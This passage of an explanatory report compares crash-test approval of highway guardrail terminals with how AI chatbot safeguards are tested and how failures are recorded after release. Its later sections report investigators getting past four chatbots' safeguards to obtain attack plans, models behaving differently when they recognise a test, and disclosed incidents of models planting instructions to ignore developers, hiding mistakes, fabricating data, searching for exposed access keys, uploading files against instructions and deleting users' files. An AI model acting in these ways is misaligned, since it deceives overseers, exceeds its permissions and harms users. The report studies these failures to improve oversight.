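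Damage from earlier crashes or other causes is easier to study. Meng used Google Street View to inspect 298 terminals of various designs in six states between 2011 and 2018, and found that 28 per cent were visibly damaged on at least one date. One ET-Plus in North Carolina may have stayed in use with damage for almost four years. Meng classed 18 per cent of the 1,000 observations as minor damage and 8 per cent as severe, but often counted the same damaged terminal several times.

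Meng then modelled five kinds of damage to an ET-Plus and simulated a small car hitting each one at 62 miles an hour under the conditions of Test 3-30:

| Condition of the terminal | Car's average deceleration | Change from undamaged |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 14.9 g | |
| Head tilted slightly up | 7.9 g | 47% lower |
| Head tilted slightly down | 16.1 g | 8% higher |
| First post broken, rail deformed | 18.3 g | 23% higher |
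| Head bent down, rail deformed | 19.1 g | 28% higher |
| Head bent up, rail deformed | 22.6 g | 52% higher |

The one gentler result is misleading, because the car in that simulation hit the guardrail again. All three kinds of severe damage made the crash considerably harsher. But no simulated car rolled over or was pierced by the rail, so such damage alone does not reproduce the worst crashes on record.

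These figures are useful mainly as comparisons. Even with the undamaged terminal, the simulated roof crush was 142 millimetres, well over the MASH limit of 102, and Meng had no measurements of vehicle deformation from real tests to check it against. The simulations covered only one type of impact and only wooden posts. They also left out terminals with the first two posts broken, where the head drops and the device can hardly work, so they probably understate the effect of the worst damage.

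### How independent the verdict is

Three of the nine laboratories GAO examined were independent, two belonged to companies that develop roadside hardware, three were affiliated with universities, and one was run by a state highway department. Six of the nine could test products developed by employees of their own parent organisation. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute, one of the nine, had tested its own ET-Plus.

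An international standard requires laboratories to identify conflicts of interest and protect their staff from undue pressure, but it is general enough that each laboratory can interpret it differently. Only two of the six told GAO that they kept a device's designers out of the decision on whether it had passed, and only one had the policy in writing. Four of the nine would advise a developer on how to redesign a device that had failed, and five would not.

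GAO called this a potential threat to independence but did not report that any laboratory had passed a device it should have failed. A different laboratory, Southwest Research Institute in Texas, ran the 2014 and 2015 tests of the ET-Plus, so the original laboratory's double role is unlikely to explain the original passes.

Other federal programmes are stricter. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration checks that new cars meet safety standards, it buys them from dealers, avoids laboratories owned by manufacturers, and decides for itself whether they pass. The Energy Star label for efficient appliances let manufacturers certify their own products until GAO showed the weakness by submitting fictitious ones, and outside bodies now verify the results.

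GAO recommended that FHWA set up third-party verification of crash tests and tell laboratories how to separate design from testing. The Department of Transportation agreed to both recommendations in 2016, but GAO still listed them as open in April 2026. FHWA had drafted guidance on separating the roles and was waiting for an update of MASH before arranging third-party verification.

The 2015 crash review was not fully independent either. FHWA, which had issued the letters for these terminals, selected the 161 cases, partly before the task force was complete. Nicholas Artimovich, who had handled Harman's complaint in 2012, was one of the agency's representatives on the task force. The outside experts could correct the agency's reading of the cases it sent them, but they had less control over which cases it sent. However, the published review lists all 1,231 cases and gives reasons for the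 exclusions, so critics can check them.

### Defects, performance limitations and faulty installations

Trinity's spokesman said the 2015 review supported the company's view that the ET-Plus "performs as designed", according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. A terminal can perform as designed and still kill someone, so it helps to separate three explanations for a bad outcome.

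A defect is a fault in design or manufacture that makes a terminal fail in a crash it ought to handle. A performance limitation is a real-world condition in which a terminal that passed its tests may not protect people. A faulty installation departs from the manufacturer's drawings or from accepted practice. AASHTO and FHWA treat faulty installation as one kind of performance limitation, but this report separates them because their remedies differ. The manufacturer has to correct a defect, and the highway department has to correct a faulty installation. A performance limitation is a matter for those who write the standard or choose where to use the device.

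The distinction is harder to apply to actual crashes. In Missouri, another vehicle hit a Ford Bronco II, which slid sideways into a four-inch ET-Plus. About two feet of rail went through the head before the rail kinked and crushed the driver's door. The Bronco rolled over and threw out both occupants, who were not wearing seat belts, and the driver died. This looks like a performance limitation, because no standard includes a side-impact test and any terminal firm enough to stop a pickup head-on will push hard against a door.

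A manufacturer can still be at fault in a kind of crash that the standard left out. If a rival terminal passed the same tests but did much less harm in side impacts, the ET-Plus would look defective by comparison, even though it had met the standard. Making that comparison would require failure rates for each design, and the 2015 review had none.

The single case of high resistance inside the head is even harder to classify. A small truck drifted off an interstate into a four-inch ET-Plus, a damaged piece of rail jammed in the head, and the rail entered the driver's footwell. If an earlier collision had damaged the rail and nobody had repaired it, maintenance was at fault. If the truck damaged the rail by striking the head too high or too low, the crash exposed a limitation of the device. If a roomier head would have let the damaged rail through, Harman was right to call the design defective.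 The site photographs were taken six days after the crash, and the reviewers could not establish what had damaged the rail.

Tennessee complained that the instructions for the X-LITE did not say how tight its bolts should be. A crew that left them too loose or too tight would therefore have broken no instruction. If the tightness matters, the omission is better described as a defect in the product than as bad installation, because the instructions are part of what the state bought.

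### Where a test matrix should stop

Manufacturers reply that no set of tests can include every crash. MASH, as AASHTO and FHWA quote it, likewise describes terminals as tested in "selected idealized situations" meant to represent most collisions but not all. Cost is a serious constraint. Testing every combination of five speeds, four angles, three vehicles and four points of contact would take 240 tests. At $55,000 each, they would cost $13.2 million for a single design, without varying the soil or slope. Demanding tests can also delay better hardware, and terminals tested under MASH were slow to appear.

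This is a good answer to anyone who takes a death as proof that the approval was wrong, but a weaker defence of which crashes the test matrix leaves out. That choice should depend on how often each kind of crash happens and how severe it tends to be, and the 2015 review could not establish whether the untested kinds were rare. Speed is a partial exception, because every state knows its own speed limits. A highway department that installs a terminal tested at 62 miles an hour beside a 70-mile-an-hour interstate can see the mismatch without crash data.

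Simulation is a cheaper way to study crashes outside the test matrix. Meng also simulated 20 crashes with a newer small car at 40 to 75 miles an hour, either straight on or at 15 degrees, and found no rollovers and no piercing. But Meng had validated the terminal model against only two physical tests, both with a small car hitting the end. A model like this can help engineers choose which crash to test next, but it is not yet good enough to replace the test.

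Adding tests to the matrix would not stop a manufacturer from changing the product, a crew from leaving a broken terminal in place or a laboratory from judging its own organisation's design. AASHTO and FHWA advised against more Report 350 tests of existing terminals, on the grounds that the problems they had found lay outside that test matrix. They called for research into side and corner impacts and for in-service performance evaluations, which study how installed hardware performs in actual crashes. They wanted the results used to revise the tests.

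## Whether AI safeguards fail in use for the same reasons

Someone who trusts a chatbot because its safeguards did well before release makes much the same assumptions as a state that buys a crash-tested terminal. They assume that the tests resembled real use, that the developer serves the version it tested, that businesses building on the model keep its safeguards as they were in testing, and that whoever judged the results was reasonably independent. Unlike a terminal, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

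The best public evidence on several of these points comes from GAO, which audited FHWA's eligibility letters in 2016. Ten years later, it tested four chatbots already in wide use, without telling the companies that make them.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used chatbots as of April. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and one meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and tested each chatbot once.

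According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, Brinsa's (2026) commentary on the report, the investigators opened ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They would stop a test once the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

The safeguards triggered in all four of GAO's tests, meaning that the platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. GAO got past them each time with techniques it described as common, and each chatbot gave it information for an attack in under 12 hours. GAO judged that someone with this information could probably carry out a plan based on it. It checked this through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but did not attempt an attack and could not verify every step.

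Some safeguards may have acted late. Suspending an account after the user has the information can prevent only further attempts, and one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, though GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors.

The testers succeeded in all four tests, which is more informative than the small number suggests. If testers this persistent succeeded only half the time, they would succeed in all four tests about one time in 16. For any single chatbot, one test shows only that the failure is possible. Nobody can rank the four chatbots, because GAO tried each on only one scenario and did not publish which result belonged to which chatbot. GAO also cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

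The information was not new. According to GAO, the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The safeguards' failure therefore mainly saved time and effort, though that could matter a good deal to someone with no training.

The companies' replies resembled those of Trinity and Lindsay. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the AI companies generally pointed to their policies and procedures, and said that models make mistakes or that the technology cannot stop every misuse. All four said their products had improved since the spring. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models and said it uses several layers of safeguards because it designs them "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated".

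No safeguard can stop everything, but that is a weaker defense here than it was for the X-LITE. Lindsay could say that a car at 70 miles an hour was beyond what the standard required. GAO's investigators posed as beginners and used common techniques, which seems closer to an ordinary attempt at misuse than to an extreme one. They also tested the products as subscribers get them, with whatever layers the companies had in place, so the layered design does not excuse the result.

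### Acceptable answers that add up to a failure

According to Brinsa's account of OpenAI's letter to GAO, the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and judged that all but three (99.1 per cent) met its current policy. Yet every platform, including ChatGPT, produced information that GAO considered viable for an attack.

Both results can be correct because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure is a success rate per answer. GAO asked whether a determined user could obtain something dangerous, which depends on the whole conversation.

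If each answer independently has the same chance *p* of being bad, the chance of at least one bad answer among *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. OpenAI's count of three failures in 325 answers puts *p* at about 0.9 per cent, which gives a 9 per cent chance of a bad answer in a conversation of ten answers, 60 per cent in one of a hundred and 95 per cent over all 325. To bring the chance for a hundred answers down to 1 per cent, the developer would have to cut *p* to about one in 10,000, roughly a ninetieth of that estimate.

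The calculation leaves out how one attempt can affect the next in a real conversation. A user who is refused can try something else, which may make the safeguard more likely to fail later. But a safeguard that takes account of earlier requests may become stricter as the conversation goes on, and the company may close the account. The calculation also assumes that one bad answer is enough to do harm, when a plan may need several.

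The formula leaves out a second way to fail. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, while the answers together give the user what no single answer would. A stricter filter on individual answers might then do little except block more legitimate requests. The safeguard would have to assess the whole conversation, and perhaps several conversations from the same account.

A tally that one of the companies gave GAO has the same weakness. The company's representatives said that about a third of more than 300 prompts had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections toward something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, the GAO official who described the exchange, thought the representatives were almost showing off the safeguards, and replied, "We got the nefarious information that we were after." He did not name the company, but it may have been OpenAI, since the total is close to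 325.

Crash testing avoids this problem because the laboratory judges the whole crash. In the 2017 Missouri crash, the ET-Plus flattened about ten feet of rail correctly before the rail tore and entered the car. An engineer who scored each foot separately would have given that terminal a high mark. Some AI tests run for a whole conversation, including Anthropic's tests with a simulated user. Those tests are a better guide to what GAO found than a refusal rate on single requests.

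### Whether the tests resemble real use

GAO's investigators started with prepared prompts from public sources, including academic studies, and all four chatbots refused them. The safeguards failed only after the investigators moved beyond that list. A fixed list of published prompts is about as close as AI comes to a test matrix.

This looks like the pattern with side and corner impacts, but the cause is less clear. Developers may have trained their models on the published prompts or similar ones, and the good result would then partly reflect familiarity. Or the prompts may have been easy to recognise as harmful. The investigators also spent more effort on each chatbot as the test went on, so persistence and unfamiliarity increased together. To separate their effects, a tester would have to give a safeguard the same number of familiar and unfamiliar requests, with the same harm at stake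 in both.

Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports on an outside test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. They tried ten chatbots on 18 scenarios in November and December 2025 and found that most were willing to help plan violent attacks. The test covered more products and situations than GAO's, but the two results measure different failures, because a chatbot can be willing to help without giving viable information, which was GAO's stricter standard.

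Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) is the fullest account of misuse by real attackers. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons and biology. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and sellers of commercial spyware.

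In one case, a Russian espionage group used Claude to automate much of its work. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and embassies, that the group had targeted in planning, reconnaissance or live operations, according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026). In an operation like this, a model carries out many steps, some of which may look like ordinary office or programming work, so a set of single harmful requests does not closely resemble it.

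Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case it published, so at least one layer of its safeguards eventually worked. But the Russian group had already reached live operations, so the earlier layers had let much of its activity through. These cases cannot be used to infer a failure rate, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new, says they are not typical misuse, and could not include operations that nobody detected.

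Only one of the cases involved Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model without permission. These newer models may have better safeguards, but they may also have had fewer malicious users during the period, or malicious users whom Anthropic has not caught. Without an estimate of how often people tried to misuse them, the scarcity of cases is only weak evidence that their safeguards work.

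Developers sometimes deliberately leave a kind of misuse out of their tests. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, which includes disinformation and attempts to influence elections, from its pre-release safety tests. Anthropic's misuse report gives about 40 pages to influence operations, so this misuse occurs, at least with a competitor's models. Leaving it out of the tests can be reasonable if the developer catches it later, but then a good pre-release result is no evidence about that misuse.

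### Whether people get the version that the developer tested

GAO opened ordinary accounts, just as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars from dealers, so it tested what the public was getting at the time. The companies object that the public now gets something else. According to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), GAO tested in the spring and finished its audit in October, and all four companies had changed their products by the time the report came out in November.

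The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the companies' own tests, since a good result can also become obsolete if a few months of updates are enough to make a bad one so. Trinity narrowed the guide channels of the ET-Plus once, and FHWA took nearly seven years to find out. An AI developer may change a model, its system prompt or its classifiers many times in that time. SecureBio saw refusals change sharply between versions of GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three weeks.

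Most such changes are probably improvements, but the score can also fall, as it did slightly from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Fable 5.1. GAO's result is still good evidence about the spring versions but weaker evidence about the current ones. The companies' assurances of improvement alone do not show how much has changed and, as Brinsa argues, are no substitute for running the test again.

The tested version can also have fewer protections than the one on sale. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it red-teams its models and adds protections such as monitoring and enforcement at the product level. A test of the model alone may therefore make the product look less safe than it is.

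### Whether businesses configure the model as the developer tested it

Many people use a model only through a product from a company other than its developer, such as a customer-service assistant or a programming tool. That company writes the system prompt and decides what the model can do. Its role is similar to that of the highway crew, which installs a terminal that someone else designed and tested.

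A model's failure rate can depend heavily on how it is deployed. Claude Fable 5.1 failed Anthropic's test on harmful requests about eleven times as often with no system prompt as in the company's own application. Even if outer safeguards narrow that gap in actual use, a buyer who saw only the application's figure would underestimate how often the model fails without a system prompt.

GAO's test does not help much here because its investigators used the companies' own products. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test helps more because it included chatbots such as Snapchat's My AI and Replika alongside ChatGPT and Claude. Testing the finished product can catch a weak configuration, but it does not show whether the fault lies in the model or in what the business did with it.

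An inspector can check installed roadside hardware against the manufacturer's drawings. To check an AI product, an inspector would need the business's system prompt, which the business usually keeps private, and the developer's description of the configuration it tested. If the developer never said that its results depended on a certain kind of system prompt, a business that didn't use that kind would be in the same position as a Tennessee crew with no instructions on how tightly to fasten the bolts.

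### Who gives the verdict

Developers do use outside testers. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with three independent groups (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs). OpenAI described their role as "an additional layer of validation for key risks", and it still makes the decision itself.

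OpenAI compared the 325 responses with its own policy and found that three fell short. GAO judged the information it had obtained by its own standard, whether someone could probably carry out the plan, and found a failure. Neither standard is obviously wrong, but a developer that writes the policy, grades the answers and sells the product has more reason to prefer the more lenient one than GAO, which had no product at stake. GAO also asked outside specialists whether the information would work.

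Engineering judgement can also go wrong without bad faith. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first dismissed a set of flaws in one of its AI agents as useless to an attacker, but outside researchers then showed that the flaws were serious. The same kind of judgement let both guardrail terminals skip some of their crash tests, but in OpenAI's case the researchers tested the assumption before the company had to learn from an attack.

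GAO withheld the prompts and detailed results to prevent misuse, so most readers can't easily check its verdict and have to trust its experts. The companies can check it more easily because GAO shared its findings with them on request, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

### Models that recognise a test

A steel terminal behaves the same whether or not it is being observed, but a language model responds to everything in its input, including signs that the input is artificial, such as an implausibly tidy scenario or a request in the style of a well-known test. Developers have reported models stating in their output during an evaluation that it looked like a test. If a model behaves more safely when such signs are present, its test results will overstate how safe it is in use.

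Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and run the pollution controls fully only during them. Engineers wrote that software to cheat, but a developer that trains a language model on many test-like requests may get one that behaves best on such requests, even if nobody intended this and the model has no plan to deceive.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may go along with something it would refuse if the danger seemed real. So when a model mentions that it is probably in a test, the developer can't tell from that remark alone which way to correct the score. Developers can learn more by running the same task with and without the signs of a test and comparing what the model does, but this works only if the testers know which signs the model responds to.

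Covert testing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. GAO's investigators looked like ordinary subscribers, so there was no obvious reason for the companies or their models to treat them differently. A model might still have detected something suspicious in the requests. If that made its responses more cautious, GAO's results would have been too favourable, but all four chatbots failed anyway. This kind of detection casts more doubt on a pass than on a failure, and most of the results that developers rely on for release are passes.

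### Where the comparison with guardrails breaks down

Side impacts on terminals happen at a rate that depends on roads, weather and driving, so engineers could in principle measure that rate and decide whether the tests should cover them. People who want to misuse a model deliberately look for its weak points, whereas drivers do not look for the angle at which a terminal works worst. Anthropic reports that persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards, and an earlier GAO brief mentions researchers who said they had beaten a new system's safeguards a day after its release.

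A failure that is rare in testing can therefore become common in use once people learn how to cause it, even if the developer has changed nothing. The average failure rate across all users also matters less than it does for roadside hardware, because an AI safeguard may stop nearly every casual request and still fail against the few people most likely to do serious harm.

This is also why GAO could not publish its evidence as AASHTO and FHWA did. Their 2015 review listed all 1,231 crash cases, which no driver could use to make a terminal fail more often, whereas a full account of how a chatbot's safeguards failed could help attackers. Withholding the details is sensible, but it makes it hard for independent researchers to repeat the work or dispute its conclusions.

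AI safeguards are much easier to repair than roadside hardware, at least when the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's computers and users reach it over the internet. FHWA had to ask the states how many X-LITEs they had, and crews had to visit each terminal they replaced. The developer of a hosted model can change a safeguard for everyone at once. Anthropic says it used what it learned from the misuse cases to strengthen its safeguards. But a bad change spreads just as quickly, and a hasty fix may block a lot of legitimate work.

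A developer cannot centrally repair a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. In April 2026, lawmakers saw a demonstration of American and foreign models with their built-in protections disabled, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The developer can improve the next version but cannot recall copies already on other people's machines.

Guardrail terminals of the same design differ in their exact dimensions, installation and damage, so a failure may be specific to one terminal. Users of a hosted model generally share the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and often the same filters, so a weakness that one person finds is likely to be there for many others. This also lets the developer replay a failed conversation on the same model and try it again after a fix, which a road engineer cannot do with a fatal crash. The developer may need to replay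 it many times, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

The developer usually has a record of what happened, too. Investigators never learned how fast the car in the Missouri crash was going, whereas OpenAI could review 325 responses. Developers can also use logs to trace an operation spread over many sessions. In 2024 one developer told GAO that it collected information from users who broke its rules and restricted their access. But the company holds these records, so an outsider may know that a safeguard failed but not how often.

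Logs record a model's answers but seldom what the user did next. A bad guardrail crash leaves a wrecked car beside the road and usually a police report, whereas harm from a chatbot's answer may come weeks later and somewhere else, or not at all. ABC News reported that authorities said gunmen in Florida and Canada had used AI to plan mass shootings, but a developer will often have no way to learn whether a user acted on an answer.

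Even when the harm is known, it is hard to judge how much the model contributed, especially if the information was already public. Anthropic tries to estimate how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, which requires guessing what the attackers would have managed without it. Tennessee came to doubt the X-LITE because people had died in crashes where a rail visibly went through the car. An AI safeguard could fail many times without producing such clear evidence, so its developer has to look for failures in the conversations.

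## Who records failures in use

To find out how well a terminal works on the road, an engineer needs to know which model each car hit, how the car hit it, what happened to the people inside, and how many terminals of that model are installed. Police officers, repair crews and state offices each hold some of this information, and most of them collect it for other reasons. With AI, one company often holds nearly all the evidence, but that company may also have the most to lose by publishing it.

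### Police officers and repair crews

Police officers attend most serious crashes and record the vehicle, the driver and the injuries, but they are less reliable in recording details about the terminal. Telling one terminal from another takes some training, and officers gain nothing by doing it. GAO noted in its 2016 review that police records may not consistently give the type of hardware, and that officers are unlikely to write down soil conditions, which can affect how the posts behave.

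Police records also leave out crashes that nobody reports. In many of these, the terminal probably worked and the driver could leave, so police records alone are likely to make terminals look more dangerous than they are.

Repair crews discover some of those crashes later, when they find a damaged terminal. They can inspect the hardware, but the car may be gone, and they may never learn whether anyone was hurt. They also have to replace the terminal quickly, which removes the evidence. Taking photographs and filling in forms keeps them beside moving traffic for longer, with no obvious benefit to them.

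### State highway departments

A state highway department is in the best position to combine police and repair records, but in 2016 many departments lacked a full record of what they had installed. Of the 44 states and territories that answered GAO's survey, 29 said they collected inventory data on terminals and crash cushions. Eighteen of those described the work as ongoing, and 12 of the 18 had been collecting data only since 2014. Officials in four states told GAO that their inventories might not include a device's location or condition.

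Only six of the 44 had carried out a formal in-service performance evaluation of any roadside hardware in the previous ten years. GAO searched the literature back to 1993 and found just 14 published evaluations that combined crash data with prompt visits to crash sites.

Officials in four of the five states that GAO interviewed mentioned limited money or data. The fifth had built a web application that lets maintenance crews record the type and location of every terminal from a mobile device, and officials there called it relatively inexpensive. Officials in another state said they try out each new proprietary device at a sample of sites for 12 to 18 months before approving it. The state does not publish the results, so other states cannot learn from them.

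States may have reasons besides cost not to record failures. A state that documents them may have to replace terminals it chose itself, and lawyers for injured drivers may ask for the records. Without records, the state can truthfully say it knows of no problem. No state reported a problem with the ET-Plus in a 2012 survey, but that is weak evidence that the ET-Plus was safe if most states had no system for noticing problems.

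### People who sue

People suing a manufacturer have a much stronger reason to look for failures. Joshua Harman's crash cases became one of the sources for the 2015 review of extruding terminals. Lawsuits can also uncover internal documents that nobody could otherwise obtain, as Harman's did with Trinity's emails.

However, a litigant collects evidence against one product. Harman had no reason to record crashes in which an ET-Plus worked or a competitor's terminal failed. Litigation can also keep other investigators away, as it kept GAO away from the ET-Plus crashes.

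### FHWA's trial of routine data collection

Crash-test guidelines have recommended in-service evaluations since 1981. In 2015 FHWA began a pilot to test whether road agencies could collect the data with their existing staff and procedures. FHWA (2021) describes how the pilot worked in California, Massachusetts, Missouri and Pennsylvania, and on the Pennsylvania Turnpike.

When a traffic operations centre learned of a crash, it sent police and a maintenance crew as usual. A maintenance worker checked whether the crash qualified, photographed the terminal and, in some areas, filled in a form, then sent everything to a contact at the agency. If an ambulance had taken anyone from the scene, the contact alerted FHWA, which could arrange for federal crash investigators to visit. They generally arrived within three days and investigated 58 crashes in all. Massachusetts used its own staff for every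 crash.

The agencies collected data on 567 crashes, which is good evidence that the method is practical. They had more trouble identifying the hardware. The study excluded 61 crashes that did not meet its criteria, including 22 in which nobody could determine the type of terminal, even though FHWA had trained the data collectors. Missouri made a dashboard card to help its staff tell terminals apart.

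The pilot covered only head-on crashes by a single passenger vehicle, and only the kinds of impact that the crash-test standards generally anticipate. It therefore left out side impacts, which the 2015 review had just identified as a danger. The data collectors classified each terminal by its head alone, so the results combine the flared and tangent versions of the X-LITE. They also did not assess whether crews had assembled the terminals correctly, so the results combine well-assembled terminals with badly assembled ones.

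FHWA did not compare the devices, because it wanted to test the method first. That was reasonable, but after three years of data collection the pilot had not shown whether any terminal was more dangerous than another. The study's main practical advice was to make collecting data part of normal operations and use the same procedure for crashes of every severity. If specialists examine only the worst crashes, their files will include details missing from the files on milder crashes, making the two hard to compare.

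National guidance followed with the National Academies' *Data Collection Practices for Use with In-Service Performance Evaluations* (2024), which gives transportation agencies a data-collection method, a manual and an implementation plan. It covers both individual investigations and permanent programmes.

### What an AI developer can see

The developer of a hosted model can search its logs for failures that nobody has reported.

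OpenAI has described one such search. It uses models to review past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. OpenAI then groups the results to find common themes. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It is also poorly suited to finding misuse, since someone who gets dangerous help may be satisfied with the conversation.

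OpenAI also monitors agents while they work. *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, describes a system that checks an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and can stop the conversation. OpenAI says that a flag means only that the actions need review, and that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work, so counting flags does not give the number of failures.

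Automated monitoring can miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. That figure covers production incidents in general, so the share may differ for safeguard failures.

Developers also have staff who investigate misuse, such as the Anthropic team whose findings appear in the company's September 2026 misuse report. Developers have good reason to record failures because each case can help them improve the safeguards. Deciding whether to publish the cases is harder. Publishing can warn other companies and make the developer look vigilant, but it also reveals that criminals or spies found the product useful. A developer can reduce that embarrassment by publishing the cases it stopped.

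### Outside testers and public databases

Outside testers can report failures more freely. A public auditor such as GAO has little to lose by publishing them, though a private firm that depends on developers for access or fees may be more cautious. But testers know only about their own attempts, so they cannot tell how often a safeguard fails for other people.

Public databases cover many more products. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers cases from news coverage around the world. One of its entries, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), concerns complaints from several developers that the model deleted their work without permission. The entry has an AI-generated summary and a notice that the monitor's content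 does not represent the OECD's official views.

An entry like this is useful as a lead, but it does not show how many people gave the model access to their files and lost nothing. The number of entries also does not show how many failures occurred, because one entry can cover a single event or the same fault on many computers. Sidhu and colleagues list counting repeated failures as an unsolved problem.

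Both databases depend heavily on what becomes public. Journalists tend to write about unusual or dramatic failures, and a company can keep less noticeable ones private. The AI Incident Database also has a leaderboard that encourages people to submit more reports, so entries may rise partly because contributors are more active.

### OpenAI's disclosures in September 2026

Sometimes outsiders find a failure before the developer announces it. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had been posting to a German wiki for software developers. They found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

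Gizmodo reported that two anonymous people had told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI denied a separate claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The researchers could reconstruct what had happened because the wiki kept a public edit history. Outsiders would not have a similar record of activity inside a company's own systems.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour by a model that departs from what its developer or user intended, along with six new reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, summarise them:

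- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- Models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model looked for exposed access keys in public code, and later fabricated earnings figures that it could not find.
- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
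- Models used an internal software repository to exchange answers between separate training samples.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services, although they had instructions to use only local files.

These reports add information that no public database could have supplied, because outsiders would have had little chance of discovering what happened in training or in the internal repository. They also suggest that finding a failure can take months. According to OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, OpenAI noticed that incident at least four months after it happened.

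Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, take longer. Security or legal obligations can also delay the details. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

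This is an improvement on having no set process, and the right to appeal may help when a team is reluctant to publish. But the appeal stays within the company, and outsiders cannot check whether deadlines were met unless they know when an employee first raised the case. The framework is about misaligned models, so it is unclear whether it would cover a user who talks a chatbot into giving dangerous help, as GAO's investigators did.

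The process is also voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events, and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits." One limit is that a company that publishes six failures can look worse than a competitor that has had more but published none.

### Combining reports from users

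Users often notice failures that the developer did not anticipate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and people complained online that it had begun to validate conspiracy theories and encourage users to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But these complaints spread partly because the examples were easy to share. A failure that affects fewer people or makes a duller story may not get the same attention.

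Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a more systematic approach, which they first put forward in 2025. It works as follows:

1. An administrator chooses the system to evaluate and decides who can report on it. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outside body.
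2. People affected by the system report specific experiences. Depending on the harm in question, the form might ask for a transcript, a description of the problem or details about the person reporting.
3. The administrator combines the reports as they come in. It might use a statistical test for one particular harm, or group similar descriptions to find problems that nobody expected.
4. If the combined reports reach a chosen threshold or show a serious pattern, the administrator acts. A developer might restore an earlier version, a hospital might change its guidelines, and an outside body might go to the press or to court.

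The closest existing model is the American system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. A single report does not show that a vaccine caused the problem, so officials check whether people report a particular side effect unusually often. Later analysis of such reports helped show that the raised risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination appeared to be limited to younger men. By contrast, the American consumer-finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing those complaints together.

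This approach would suit a fault like the reported file deletions. A programmer who loses a database usually knows it and has good reason to report it, and a few dozen reports that give the model version and its permissions could reveal a pattern. The approach would work much less well for deliberate misuse, because someone who gets help with an attack will not report it and the victim may never know that a chatbot was involved.

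Dai and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. People may not know that they can report, may not bother, or may organise a campaign of misleading reports. A developer that runs the reporting system can fix problems directly, but it can also ignore or hide the results. An outside administrator would be more independent, but it would have little information beyond the reports and might run out of money.

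### What the public record leaves out

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined reports of 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database. They looked for signs of the monitoring that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, expects of high-risk systems, and found none in 77.1 per cent of the incidents.

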